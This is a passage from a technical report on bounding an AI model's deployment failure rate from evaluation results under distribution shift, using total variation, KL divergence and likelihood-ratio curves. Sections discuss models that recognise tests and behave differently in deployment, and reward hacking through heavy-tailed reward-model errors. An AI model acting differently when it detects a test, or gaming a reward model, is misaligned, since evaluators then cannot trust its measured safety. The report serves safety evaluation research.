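The additive bound fails if a single case can do unlimited damage. Gibbs and Su give an example from the mathematician Richard Dudley that was originally about a different distance but adapts easily to TV. Suppose evaluation sessions cost nothing, while in deployment one session in n costs n dollars and the rest cost nothing. TV is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the average deployment cost stays at $1. If the rare session costs n² dollars instead, the average is n dollars and grows without limit as TV shrinks.

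Capping the loss restores the bound. If a contract limits compensation to $500 per session, a shift with a TV of 0.10 can raise the average compensation by at most $50. The factor bound doesn't need a cap, but it also gives no limit in Dudley's example, because the likelihood ratio there is infinite.

### A floor that testing cannot lower

By the rule of three, n independent tests with no failures support

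$$R_P \le \frac{3}{n} + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

More testing shrinks only the first term. With TV = 0.10, the limit is 0.101 after 3,000 clean tests and 0.100001 after 3 million. If the developer's target is one failure in a million, the second limit is still about 100,000 times the target.

To reach that target, an evaluator could allow half of it for sampling error and half for the shift. This would take 6 million clean tests and a deployment mix that differs from the evaluation mix in at most one case in 2 million. Few deployments are likely to resemble their evaluations so closely.

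A better proof could not remove the floor. Suppose deployment consists of 100 equally common types of request, and the evaluation covers 99 of them in equal shares. The missing type makes up 1% of deployment, so TV is 0.01. A model that fails on every request of the missing type and on no others passes every test, so its R_Q is zero, but its deployment risk is 0.01. Any valid bound that uses only R_Q and TV must therefore be at least 0.01 when R_Q is zero and TV is 0.01.

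But the floor is often pessimistic because TV also counts shifts between categories that the evaluator has tested well. In the three-category example, growth in the second category accounts for 0.07 of the 0.10. About 870 of 3,000 tests fall in that category, and if the model passes them all, its failure rate there is probably below 0.35%. The extra traffic in that category would then add less than 0.0003 to the overall failure rate. An evaluator who knows only the overall results and TV can't make this correction.

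### Comparison with the factor bound

Let B be the largest likelihood ratio, as before. The factor bound B·R_Q and the additive bound R_Q + TV are equal when

$$(B-1)\,R_Q = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q), \qquad \text{where } B = e^{D_\infty(P\|Q)}.$$

In the example, B = 4 and TV = 0.10, so the two bounds are equal at R_Q = 0.10/3 ≈ 0.033. The factor bound is lower than the additive bound only when failures are rarer than that.

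| Evaluation risk | Factor bound | Additive bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.1001 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 0.033 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 (vacuous) | 0.4 |

Both bounds hold at once, so an evaluator who knows B and TV can use whichever is lower.

The crossing point depends heavily on the rarest categories. Adding the earlier prompt type that makes up one in 10,000 deployment prompts raises B to 1,000 but raises TV by at most 0.0001, so the two bounds cross at about R_Q = 0.0001. At R_Q = 0.001, the factor bound is vacuous and the additive bound is about 0.101, though the order-2 Rényi bound is lower.

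TV adds up absolute changes in probability and ignores how large they are relative to the original shares. Gibbs and Su illustrate this by comparing two distributions over ten categories with a uniform one. Here, the uniform distribution represents the evaluation and the other two represent deployments. In the first deployment, one category grows from 0.1 to 0.6, four stay at 0.1 and five disappear. In the second, five categories grow from 0.1 to 0.2 and five disappear. TV is 0.5 in both cases, but the largest ratio of deployment to evaluation probability is 6 in the first and 2 in the second. If the evaluation risk is 0.01, the factor bound is 0.06 for the first deployment and 0.02 for the second, while the additive bound is 0.51 for both.

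### A limit on the ratio also limits TV

If D_∞(P‖Q) ≤ ε, then TV(P,Q) ≤ 1 − e^{−ε}. To prove this, write p and q for the probabilities (or densities) of a case under P and Q. The assumption means that p ≤ e^ε q for every case, or equivalently q ≥ e^{−ε} p. Sason and Verdú (2016), in *f-Divergence Inequalities via Functional Domination*, express the same fact by writing e^{−D_∞(P‖Q)} as the smallest value of dQ/dP. Since e^{−ε} is at most 1, the smaller of p and q is also at least e^{−ε} p. Summing over all cases, and using the fact that the overlap of P and Q is 1 − TV, gives

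$$1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sum_z \min\{p(z),q(z)\} \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\sum_z p(z) = e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

The limit is exact in the earlier example of a release to English speakers only, where D_∞ is ln 2 and TV is 0.5. In the three-category example, the limit is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, far above the true TV of 0.10.

An evaluator who knows only B gains nothing by converting it to TV. The additive bound would be R_Q + 1 − 1/B, which exceeds the factor bound by

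$$R_Q + 1 - \frac1B - B R_Q = (B-1)\Big(\frac1B - R_Q\Big).$$

This is positive whenever R_Q is below 1/B, and both bounds are vacuous when R_Q is at least 1/B. The additive bound is useful only when the evaluator has separate evidence that TV is small.

A small TV does not imply a small D_∞. In the evaluation that covers 99 of 100 request types, TV is only 0.01 but D_∞ is infinite. (Gibbs and Su give the general case, which covers n − 1 of n types.) If R_Q is 0.001, the additive bound is 0.011, almost exactly the true maximum of 0.01099, while the factor bound gives no information.

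A small TV doesn't bound KL divergence either. Sason and Verdú note that KL divergence can be arbitrarily large, though finite, even when TV is arbitrarily small. However, a bound on KL divergence also bounds TV, by Pinsker's inequality.

A partial converse holds when every case has a reasonable probability in evaluation. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) proves that D_∞ is at most TV divided by the smallest evaluation probability, provided that Q covers everything in P. In the three-category example this gives 0.10/0.01 = 10, or a factor of about 22,000. An intermediate step in the proof is much sharper:

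$$B \le 1 + \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\min_z q(z)} = 1 + \frac{0.10}{0.01} = 11.$$

If no event's probability can rise by more than 0.10, a category with a share of 0.01 can grow to at most 0.11. For individual prompts, the smallest probability is so close to zero that this limit is useless.

### Scoring fixed responses instead of the model's own

Many alignment benchmarks pair each prompt with candidate responses that the model under test did not write, whereas in deployment the model writes its own. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) uses total variation to bound the difference between the expected loss on the candidates and the expected loss on the model's own responses.

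Razeghi assumes that the prompts have the same distribution in both settings, so the whole shift lies in the responses. If the model produces response y to prompt x with probability k(y | x), and the benchmark supplies it with probability q(y | x), then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{TV}(k(\cdot\mid x),\,q(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

The distance is the total variation (TV) between the two response distributions, averaged over prompts. Razeghi bounds the difference in risk by 2M·TV for a loss between 0 and M. Razeghi's definition of TV already includes the factor of one half, so M·TV is enough. The factor of 2 is exact only when the loss can range from −M to M.

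Razeghi also proves that the two risks agree for every possible loss only if the model and the benchmark have the same response distribution on almost every prompt. This doesn't establish that the risks differ by much for any particular loss. The paper has no experiments and gives no numerical value for TV.

The format of the data suggests that TV is usually close to 1. Suppose a benchmark stores two long responses to a prompt, and the model would write one or the other word for word with a total probability of 0.001. The TV for that prompt is then at least 0.999, so the bound is practically vacuous. The true difference in risk may be far smaller, because most differences in wording don't affect the loss. An evaluator can measure it by having the model answer the same prompts and scoring the answers. This removes this part of the shift and also measures behaviour that stored responses can't,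 such as how often the model asks for clarification instead of answering.

If the prompts differ too, the overall TV is at most the sum of the two distances, by the triangle inequality. For example, if the TV between the prompt distributions is 0.10 and the TV between the response distributions averages 0.02 over deployment prompts, the overall TV is at most 0.12.

### Choosing a model on the wrong distribution

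Developers also use evaluations to choose between models, and a shift can affect both models' risks. *MMLA* (2026), a proposal for a learning architecture with memory, includes a theorem that if the loss lies between 0 and M, the difference between two options' risks can change by up to 2M·TV. This is because one risk can rise while the other falls. A measured lead smaller than 2M·TV can reverse in deployment.

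In the three-category example, TV alone therefore cannot guarantee that a lead of less than 0.20 will hold in deployment. Suppose model A fails on every prompt in the second and third categories and on none in the first, while model B fails on 60% of prompts in the first category and on no others. A fails less often than B in evaluation (30% versus 42%) but more often in deployment (40% versus 36%).

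Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, bound the cost of such a mistake. They study *strategic classification*, in which people change their details to obtain a favourable decision, as when a loan applicant temporarily inflates a reported income. A developer can train a classifier on a forecast of these changes, but the forecast may be wrong. Let f_Q be the classifier with the lowest risk on the forecast distribution Q, and f_P the one with the lowest risk on the real distribution P. For a loss between 0 and 1,

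$$R_P(f_Q) \le R_Q(f_Q)+\mathrm{TV} \le R_Q(f_P)+\mathrm{TV} \le R_P(f_P)+2\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

The first and last steps apply the additive bound. The middle step holds because f_Q is at least as good as f_P on Q. The same argument covers a developer who picks the best of several finished models, if sampling error is negligible. With TV = 0.10, the chosen model's deployment risk is at most 0.20 above the best candidate's. This bound limits only the excess risk, so the chosen model may still be dangerous in deployment if every candidate is.

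Lv and colleagues use the result to support a training method that forecasts people's behaviour with psychological biases, such as aversion to losses, instead of assuming that everyone acts rationally. The method has a smaller upper bound on excess risk if its forecast is closer in TV to real behaviour than the rational forecast is. The proof assumes this condition, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower risk. The proof also treats P as the same for every classifier, although in this setting people may respond differently to different classifiers.

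The theorem does not give a value for TV, but the experiments imply a minimum, because a classifier's error rates on two distributions cannot differ by more than the TV between them. On a data set of credit-card customers, the classifier trained for rational behaviour was 76.1% accurate when simulated applicants behaved rationally and 69.5% accurate when they did not. Ignoring sampling error, the TV between those two distributions is therefore at least 0.066, and the bound on excess risk is at least about 0.13.

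## KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality

Evaluators rarely know the total variation distance between two sets of model responses. They more often know the KL divergence, because common training methods compute it and keep it small. Pinsker's inequality turns an upper bound on KL divergence into an upper bound on total variation distance, which can then be used to bound deployment risk.

### An average of the log-ratio

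The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the average, over deployment cases, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\ln\frac{dP}{dQ}\Big].$$

It is zero when P and Q are the same, positive otherwise, and infinite if deployment contains anything that Q excludes. In the three-category example,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = 0.60\ln 0.857 + 0.36\ln 1.241 + 0.04\ln 4 \approx 0.041.$$

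The order of P and Q matters here too, since KL(Q‖P) ≈ 0.031. These values use natural logarithms, so they are in nats. Some papers use base 2, which would turn 0.041 nats into 0.059 bits and require a conversion in the formulas below.

KL divergence is convenient when a case has several parts. Suppose that both the prompts and the model change, so that prompts have probabilities q(x) in evaluation and p(x) in deployment, and responses have probabilities k(y | x) and k′(y | x). The likelihood ratio of a prompt-response pair is the product of two ratios, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

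$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \mathrm{KL}(p\|q) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\mathrm{KL}(k'(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,k(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

If the parts of an interaction are independent, the chain rule implies that their KL divergences add, so the total grows with the length of the interaction.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) limits KL divergence directly. It trains a language model to score highly on a reward model, a second network fitted to people's judgements. The training objective subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new model's responses and the original's. The penalty is meant to keep the new model close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024). Some developers adjust the penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target. If Q is the distribution of the original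 model's responses and P is the new model's, the failure rate measured on the original and the KL divergence together bound the new model's failure rate.

A KL limit covers only the outputs it is applied to. In its first training runs on real user prompts, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* applied the KL penalty to the first token the model generated instead of the first token of the reply. The first generated token opened a hidden block of reasoning, so the penalty did not cover the replies, and they collapsed.

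### Pinsker's inequality

For any P and Q,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}.$$

The proof first reduces the problem to a single event. Take any event A, with probability a in deployment and b in evaluation. By the chain rule, KL(P‖Q) equals the divergence between the two answers to "is the case in A?" plus the average divergence that remains once the answer is known. The second part is never negative, so

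$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) \ge \mathrm{kl}(a,b), \qquad \mathrm{kl}(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The function kl is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. The inequality is a case of *data processing*, the principle that discarding detail cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

As a function of a, kl(a, b) has value 0 and slope 0 at a = b, and its second derivative, 1/(a(1 − a)), is at least 4. Therefore kl(a, b) ≥ 2(a − b)². For the event with the largest gap, a − b equals TV, and rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality.

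Combined with the additive bound, for a loss between 0 and 1,

$$R_P \le R_Q + \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}.$$

In the example, the added term is √(0.041/2) ≈ 0.143, while the true TV is 0.10. TV is the same in both directions, so the evaluator may also use the reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P) ≈ 0.031, which gives a term of 0.125.

Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, looks for the largest TV that a given KL divergence allows. When the divergence is small, Pinsker's bound is nearly the best possible. For example, two coins that land heads 57.1% and 42.9% of the time have a KL divergence of 0.041 and a TV of 0.142, which is close to the most that Pinsker's inequality allows. The three-category shift has a lower TV only because much of its KL divergence comes from the rare third category.

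The chain rule also allows us to add divergences before taking the square root, which gives a tighter bound. Suppose new serving software adds an average of 0.002 nats per response to the divergence in the example. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the total of 0.043 gives 0.146, while applying it separately to the prompts and responses and adding the results gives 0.174.

For a lightly fine-tuned model, the bound can be fairly small. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* reports an experiment in which the fine-tuned model had a KL divergence of 0.00046 from the original. If that is the average divergence for the next token, the probability that this token belongs to any given set, such as a list of offensive words, changes by at most 0.015 on average over prompts. This bound still isn't much use to a developer who needs the rate of such tokens to stay below one in a thousand.

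### Large divergences

Pinsker's inequality is vacuous from KL = 2 nats, where the square root reaches 1. An inequality published by Bretagnolle and Huber in 1978 doesn't have this problem:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}}.$$

The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is below 1 for every finite divergence. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends it as arguably more useful than Pinsker's, since it is looser by at most a factor of √2 when the divergence is small. In the example, it gives 0.200 instead of 0.143. The two bounds are equal at about 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber is lower for larger divergences.

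An upper bound on TV that is below 1 may still be too weak to usefully bound risk. When the KL divergence is 2 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound on TV is 0.930, so the bound on R_P is vacuous once R_Q reaches 0.07. At 5 nats, the bound on TV is 0.997.

*Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on RLHF, bounds TV by the smaller of Pinsker's bound and a slightly weaker variant of Bretagnolle–Huber, 1 − ½e^{−KL}. In its simulations, the true TV never exceeded this bound, but at small divergences the bound was about ten times the true TV. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) improves the variant's factor of ½ to about 0.69, which lowers the bound at 2 nats from 0.932 to 0.906. Better constants therefore lower the bound only slightly when the divergence is large.

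### KL divergence and max-divergence

KL(P‖Q) is the average of the log density ratio log(p/q) under P, and D_∞(P‖Q) is its maximum, so KL(P‖Q) ≤ D_∞(P‖Q). The order-2 Rényi divergence lies between them. In the example, KL is 0.041, the order-2 divergence is 0.114 and D_∞ is 1.386.

It follows that TV ≤ √(D_∞/2). This bound is looser, for every positive D_∞, than the one that follows directly from the limit on the likelihood ratio, TV ≤ 1 − e^{−D_∞}. In the example, the two bounds are 0.83 and 0.75. As with TV, KL divergence helps only when the evaluator has separate evidence that it is small.

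### What the square root wastes on rare failures

With R_Q = 0.001, Pinsker's inequality gives R_P ≤ 0.144. Most of that 0.144 comes from one step in the proof, which replaces the second derivative 1/(a(1 − a)) with its minimum, 4. The second derivative equals 4 only at a = 1/2 and is already 101 at a = 0.01, so raising the probability of a rare event takes far more KL divergence than Pinsker's inequality implies.

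The remedy is to stop before that step. Let A be the event that the model fails. Data processing then gives

$$\mathrm{kl}(R_P,R_Q) \le \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q).$$

Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove the same inequality for any loss between 0 and 1. Their proof converts each loss into a pass or fail by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and counting a failure if the number is no greater than the loss. A case with loss 0.3 then fails with probability 0.3, so the overall failure probabilities equal R_P and R_Q.

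The bound is the largest R_P that satisfies the inequality. It has no closed-form formula, but it can be found by bisection because kl(R_P, R_Q) increases as R_P moves above R_Q. For R_Q = 0.001 and a divergence of 0.041, the bound is about 0.020, about one seventh of the 0.144 from Pinsker's inequality.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give a closed formula that is partway between the two. It comes from a refined Pinsker inequality due to Ordentlich and Weinberger, which replaces the constant 2 in kl(a, b) ≥ 2(a − b)² by the largest factor that is valid for every a:

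$$R_P \le R_Q + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}{\varphi(R_Q)}}, \qquad \varphi(q) = \frac{\ln((1-q)/q)}{1-2q}.$$

The factor φ is 2 at q = ½ and grows without limit, but only logarithmically, as q approaches 0. The table compares the bounds for the three-category example, where the factor bound uses the largest ratio, 4.

| Evaluation risk | Pinsker | Refined Pinsker | Inverted kl | Factor bound |
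|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.143 | 0.067 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| 0.001 | 0.144 | 0.078 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.153 | 0.103 | 0.050 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.243 | 0.222 | 0.195 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.343 | 0.333 | 0.321 | 0.8 |

No bound that uses only R_Q and KL(P‖Q) can be lower than the inverted bound. Mansour and colleagues' construction attains it. At R_Q = 0.001, the construction makes every failing case about 20 times as probable, which gives a divergence of 0.041 and a deployment failure rate of 0.020. That failure rate is five times the factor bound, so a small average log-ratio is still a weak guarantee against rare failures. Reducing the evaluation risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the inverted bound by less than half.

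To guarantee that a failure rate of 0.001 no more than doubles, the evaluator needs a KL divergence below about 0.0004. Proving the same guarantee with Pinsker's inequality would require a divergence below 0.000002.

Inversion also helps at large divergences. *Lost and Found in Translation* (2026) uses the same method in a different setting and notes that the inverted bound becomes vacuous only when the divergence exceeds −ln R_Q. For R_Q = 0.001, that threshold is 6.9 nats, and the inverted bound at 2 nats is 0.39, whereas the bound from Pinsker's inequality is already vacuous there.

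The reverse divergence satisfies a matching inequality, kl(R_Q, R_P) ≤ KL(Q‖P). At R_Q = 0.001 it gives 0.035, which is worse than 0.020, although the reverse divergence was the better choice under Pinsker. But it can work when deployment contains something that the evaluation lacks. In the earlier case of an evaluation that covers 99 of 100 equally common request types, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, while KL(Q‖P) is ln(100/99). If R_Q is zero, the reverse inequality becomes

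$$R_P \le 1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)} = 0.01,$$

which is exactly the failure rate of a model that fails only on the missing type.

Pinsker's inequality also loosens bounds on sampling error. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that relaxing a kl bound with Pinsker's inequality gives Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average. After 3,000 tests with no failures, Hoeffding's inequality gives R_Q ≤ 0.022 at 95% confidence. Solving the kl bound directly, −ln(1 − R_Q) ≤ (ln 20)/3000, gives R_Q ≤ 0.001, which matches the rule of three.

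### Unbounded losses and heavy tails

The additive bound with TV needs a cap on the loss. KL divergence can do without one if very large losses are rare enough. Suppose the loss under Q is *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ, which means roughly that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then

$$R_P \le R_Q + \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}.$$

A loss between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = ½, which gives Pinsker's bound again. Mroueh and Nitsure, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, prove a bound of this type for the gain in reward during training, provided the original model's rewards have sub-Gaussian tails.

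Without such a condition, the bound fails completely. Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the loss has a heavy tail under Q, meaning one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, then P can be chosen to make the average loss arbitrarily large and the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

For example, suppose the damage from an evaluation session exceeds t dollars with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, so the average damage is $1.50. If deployment raises the chance of damage above $1 million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, the average rises to about $16.50, but KL(P‖Q) is only about 0.0003. The divergence is small because it multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old, and under a heavy tail that logarithm grows much more slowly than the damage. If the threshold rises and the new probability falls in proportion, the increase in average damage stays the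 same while the divergence falls towards zero. This can't happen under a light tail, because the logarithm grows at least in proportion to the damage. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average then stays bounded, and that it approaches the average under Q as the divergence goes to zero.

They were concerned about the reward model in RLHF. If its errors are heavy-tailed, a new model can get an enormous average reward from rare responses that the reward model badly overrates, while staying within a tiny KL divergence of the original and being no more useful. They called this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They found only weak evidence that it occurred in practice. Most of the reward distributions they examined from two open reward models looked light-tailed, and a search for high-scoring token sequences found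 little to exploit. A model that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

A result by Laidlaw and colleagues, presented in 2025, replaced KL with the chi-squared divergence, χ² = d_2 − 1, where d_2 is the average squared ratio from the order-2 Rényi bound. They showed that a limit on it bounds the difference between measured and true reward, provided that the two are sufficiently correlated under the original model. For losses of any size, the earlier order-2 bound with the averages subtracted becomes

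$$R_P - R_Q \le \sqrt{\chi^2(P\|Q)\,\mathrm{Var}_Q(\ell)}.$$

The loss now needs only a finite variance, which is 0.75 in the dollar example. The change that added $15 to the average has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million, so any reasonable limit would exclude it. If the limit were 0.121, the divergence in the three-category example, the average could rise by at most $0.30. But a chi-squared limit also restricts improvements. Raising a desirable behaviour from one response in a million to half of all responses produces a KL divergence of only about 6 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of 250,000.

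Light tails protect the average, but they don't protect the extremes. The earlier construction from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, in which deployment adds a shifted copy of the evaluation scores with weight 2/N, is an example, because those scores have a light, exponential tail. If the shift is ln N + D, the score that one case in N exceeds, roughly the worst to expect in N cases, rises by at least D, while

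$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) \le \frac{3}{N}\ln(1+2e^D), \qquad W_1(P,Q) \le \frac{2(\ln N + D)}{N}.$$

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. For any fixed D, both upper bounds go to zero as N grows. With N = 1 million and D = 10, the one-in-a-million score rises from 13.8 to at least 23.8, yet the KL divergence is at most 0.00004 and the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.00005.

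This is consistent with Pinsker's bound, which concerns an average. The construction matters to developers who want to forecast the worst failure among millions of conversations. For a given D and divergence, it requires a large N, and it doesn't rule out that a very cautious forecast could be safe. A limit on ratios in the tail helps. If scores above every high threshold are at most four times as common in deployment as in evaluation, the one-in-a-million deployment score is no higher than the one-in-4-million evaluation score.

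### Information about whether an interaction is a test

KL divergence also appears in bounds based on *mutual information*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses mutual information to bound how much a model's behaviour can differ between evaluation and deployment when the model may be able to recognise a test.

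Imagine a fair coin that decides whether an interaction is a test or real use. Let Q and P be the distributions of what the model observes in the two cases, and let I be the mutual information between those observations and the coin. For a fair coin,

$$I = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\big) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\big).$$

P and Q each lie at a total variation distance of TV/2 from their midpoint. Pinsker's inequality therefore makes each of the two divergences at least TV²/2, so I ≥ TV²/2. For a loss between 0 and M, it follows that

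$$|R_P-R_Q| \le M\sqrt{2I}.$$

Santos-Grueiro writes the cap as B, but in this report B is the largest likelihood ratio. If the model sees only the prompt category in the three-category example, I is 0.0086 and the limit on the gap is 0.131, which lies between the limits of 0.125 and 0.143 from the two KL divergences. I never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, even when P and Q have no cases in common, but the bound is vacuous once I reaches 0.5.

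The bound assumes that the loss is capped and that the test or deployment setting can affect the model's action only through what the model observes. The second assumption excludes a change of model version or of the software that serves the model. The definition of I also assumes that tests and real interactions are equally likely, and other proportions change the constant.

The bound can fail if the loss differs between evaluation and deployment. Santos-Grueiro lets the loss depend on the setting as well as on the action, and states that the proof does not assume equal losses in the two settings, but the proof applies the evaluation loss to the actions from both. Suppose a coding model always issues the same command, which is harmless in a test sandbox and deletes customer data in production. Its observations are identical in both settings, so I is zero and the bound on the gap is zero,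 but the true gap is M.

The same action must therefore cause the same loss in both settings. The loss may also depend on what the model observes, such as the prompt. Given those observations, the action carries no further information about the coin, so the mutual information I and the bound stay the same. An evaluator could record the command's target as part of the observation, but if the model can see whether the target is a sandbox or a production database, I rises to ln 2 and the bound becomes vacuous.

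## The exact limit on deployment risk for a given evaluation risk

Max-divergence, total variation and KL divergence each reduce the difference between P and Q to one number, and the resulting bounds are loose at different evaluation risks. In the three-category example, the factor bound is exact for rare failures and the additive bound is close for common ones, but each is far too high in the other case. An evaluator who knows how the likelihood ratio varies from case to case can instead calculate the best possible bound for every evaluation risk.

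### The worst model for a given evaluation risk

For losses between 0 and 1, let g(a) be the highest deployment risk that is possible when the evaluation risk is at most a:

$$g(a) = \max_{0\le\ell\le1}\{R_P : R_Q \le a\}.$$

Then R_P ≤ g(R_Q) for every model. No smaller function satisfies this, because for each evaluation risk a, some pattern of losses has deployment risk g(a). Kulynych and Asoodeh call any function that satisfies the inequality an *integral probability boundary*, and g the tight one. The name comes from *integral probability metrics*, which measure the largest difference, over a family of functions, between a function's averages under two distributions. For the family of all losses between 0 and 1, this metric is total variation. The boundary also describes how the largest difference depends on the evaluation average.

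To find g(a), think of a as a budget. A model that fails on a case spends the case's evaluation probability and adds its deployment probability to R_P. Cases with a ratio of 4 add four units of deployment risk for each unit spent, so the worst model fails on those first, then on the cases with the next highest ratio, until the budget runs out. In the three-category example this gives

$$g(a) = \begin{cases} 4a & 0 \le a \le 0.01,\\ 0.04 + 1.241\,(a-0.01) & 0.01 \le a \le 0.30,\\ 0.40 + 0.857\,(a-0.30) & 0.30 \le a \le 1.\end{cases}$$

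At a = 0.001 and a = 0.2, the formula gives the same maximum deployment risks as before, 0.004 and 0.276.

| Evaluation risk | Exact limit | Factor bound | Additive bound | Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.144 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.153 |
| 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.243 |
| 0.2 | 0.276 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.343 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 (vacuous) | 0.4 | 0.443 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 1 (vacuous) | 0.6 | 0.643 |
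| 0.9 | 0.914 | 1 (vacuous) | 1 (vacuous) | 1 (vacuous) |

The exact limit equals the factor bound up to R_Q = 0.01 and equals the additive bound at R_Q = 0.3. The lower of the two bounds is therefore a reasonable substitute in this example, although at R_Q = 0.1 it is 0.2, while the exact limit is 0.152.

The same curve gives a lower bound on R_P. If ℓ is a loss between 0 and 1, so is 1 − ℓ, and applying the upper bound to 1 − ℓ gives R_P ≥ 1 − g(1 − R_Q). At R_Q = 0.2, the deployment risk therefore lies between 0.171 and 0.276. In Kulynych and Asoodeh's three-group example, where the evaluation average is 0.5, the exact curve limits the deployment average to between 0.29 and 0.71, compared with 0.2 to 0.8 under the additive bound.

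Because g never decreases, an evaluator can apply it to an upper confidence limit on R_Q to get one on R_P. The limit on R_P is 0.004 after 3,000 tests without a failure and four in a million after 3 million, so it doesn't have the additive bound's floor of 0.10. A floor remains only if deployment contains cases that the evaluation excludes. The worst model can fail on all of those cases without raising its evaluation risk, so g(0) equals their share of deployment. For the evaluation that covers 99 of 100 equally common request types, g(a) = 0.01 + 0.99a.

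If the loss runs from 0 to M instead, the limit becomes M·g(R_Q/M). For example, if damage averages $2 per session in evaluation and is capped at $50 per session, the average in deployment is at most 50 × g(0.04) ≈ $3.86. Raising the cap lowers R_Q/M toward the steep start of the curve, which raises the limit. With a cap of $200 or more, or no cap at all, the limit is $8, the same as the factor bound.

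### Failures as guesses about where a case came from

Statisticians have long known this curve in a different context. Suppose someone sees a single case and has to guess whether it came from evaluation or deployment, using a test that flags some cases as "deployment". The test's *false positive rate* is the share of evaluation cases it flags, and its *true positive rate* is the share of deployment cases it flags. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) is the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate as the test flags more cases.

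We can treat each of a model's failures as a flag. The evaluation risk R_Q is then the false positive rate, and the deployment risk R_P is the true positive rate. (A loss of 0.3 corresponds to flagging a case with probability 0.3.) Finding the highest deployment risk for a given evaluation risk is therefore the same problem as finding the most powerful test for a given false positive rate.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 solves it. The best test is the *likelihood-ratio test*, which flags every case whose ratio w = dP/dQ exceeds a threshold t, and flags cases exactly at the threshold with whatever probability uses up the allowed false positives. To see why, let φ be this test, with false positive rate a, and let ℓ be any other loss with R_Q ≤ a. Where w is above t, φ is 1 and cannot be less than ℓ. Where w is below t, φ is 0 and cannot be more than ℓ. So for every case

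$$(\varphi-\ell)(w-t) \ge 0.$$

Averaging over Q gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;\ge\; t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

No loss with the same evaluation risk has a higher deployment risk than φ, so g is the ROC of the likelihood-ratio test. (If P has cases outside the support of Q, their ratio is infinite and the test flags them all.)

Several groups have worked with this curve under other names. Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, plot it upside down, with the share of missed deployment cases on the vertical axis. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) calls 1 − g a *trade-off function* and proves that any convex, continuous, non-increasing function between 0 and 1 − a can be one. So g can be any concave, continuous, non-decreasing curve between the diagonal and 1. An estimate of g that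 is not concave or falls below the diagonal must contain an error.

If a detector flags 4% of deployment cases and 1% of evaluation cases, then a model that fails on exactly the flagged cases has an evaluation risk of 0.01 and a deployment risk of 0.04, so g(0.01) is at least 0.04. Any detector, even a poor one, gives a lower bound on g in this way, but only the best detector gives an upper bound.

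### One family of straight-line bounds

The *hockey-stick divergence* connects the curve to the earlier bounds. For a number γ ≥ 0, it is the largest value, over all events, of the deployment probability minus γ times the evaluation probability:

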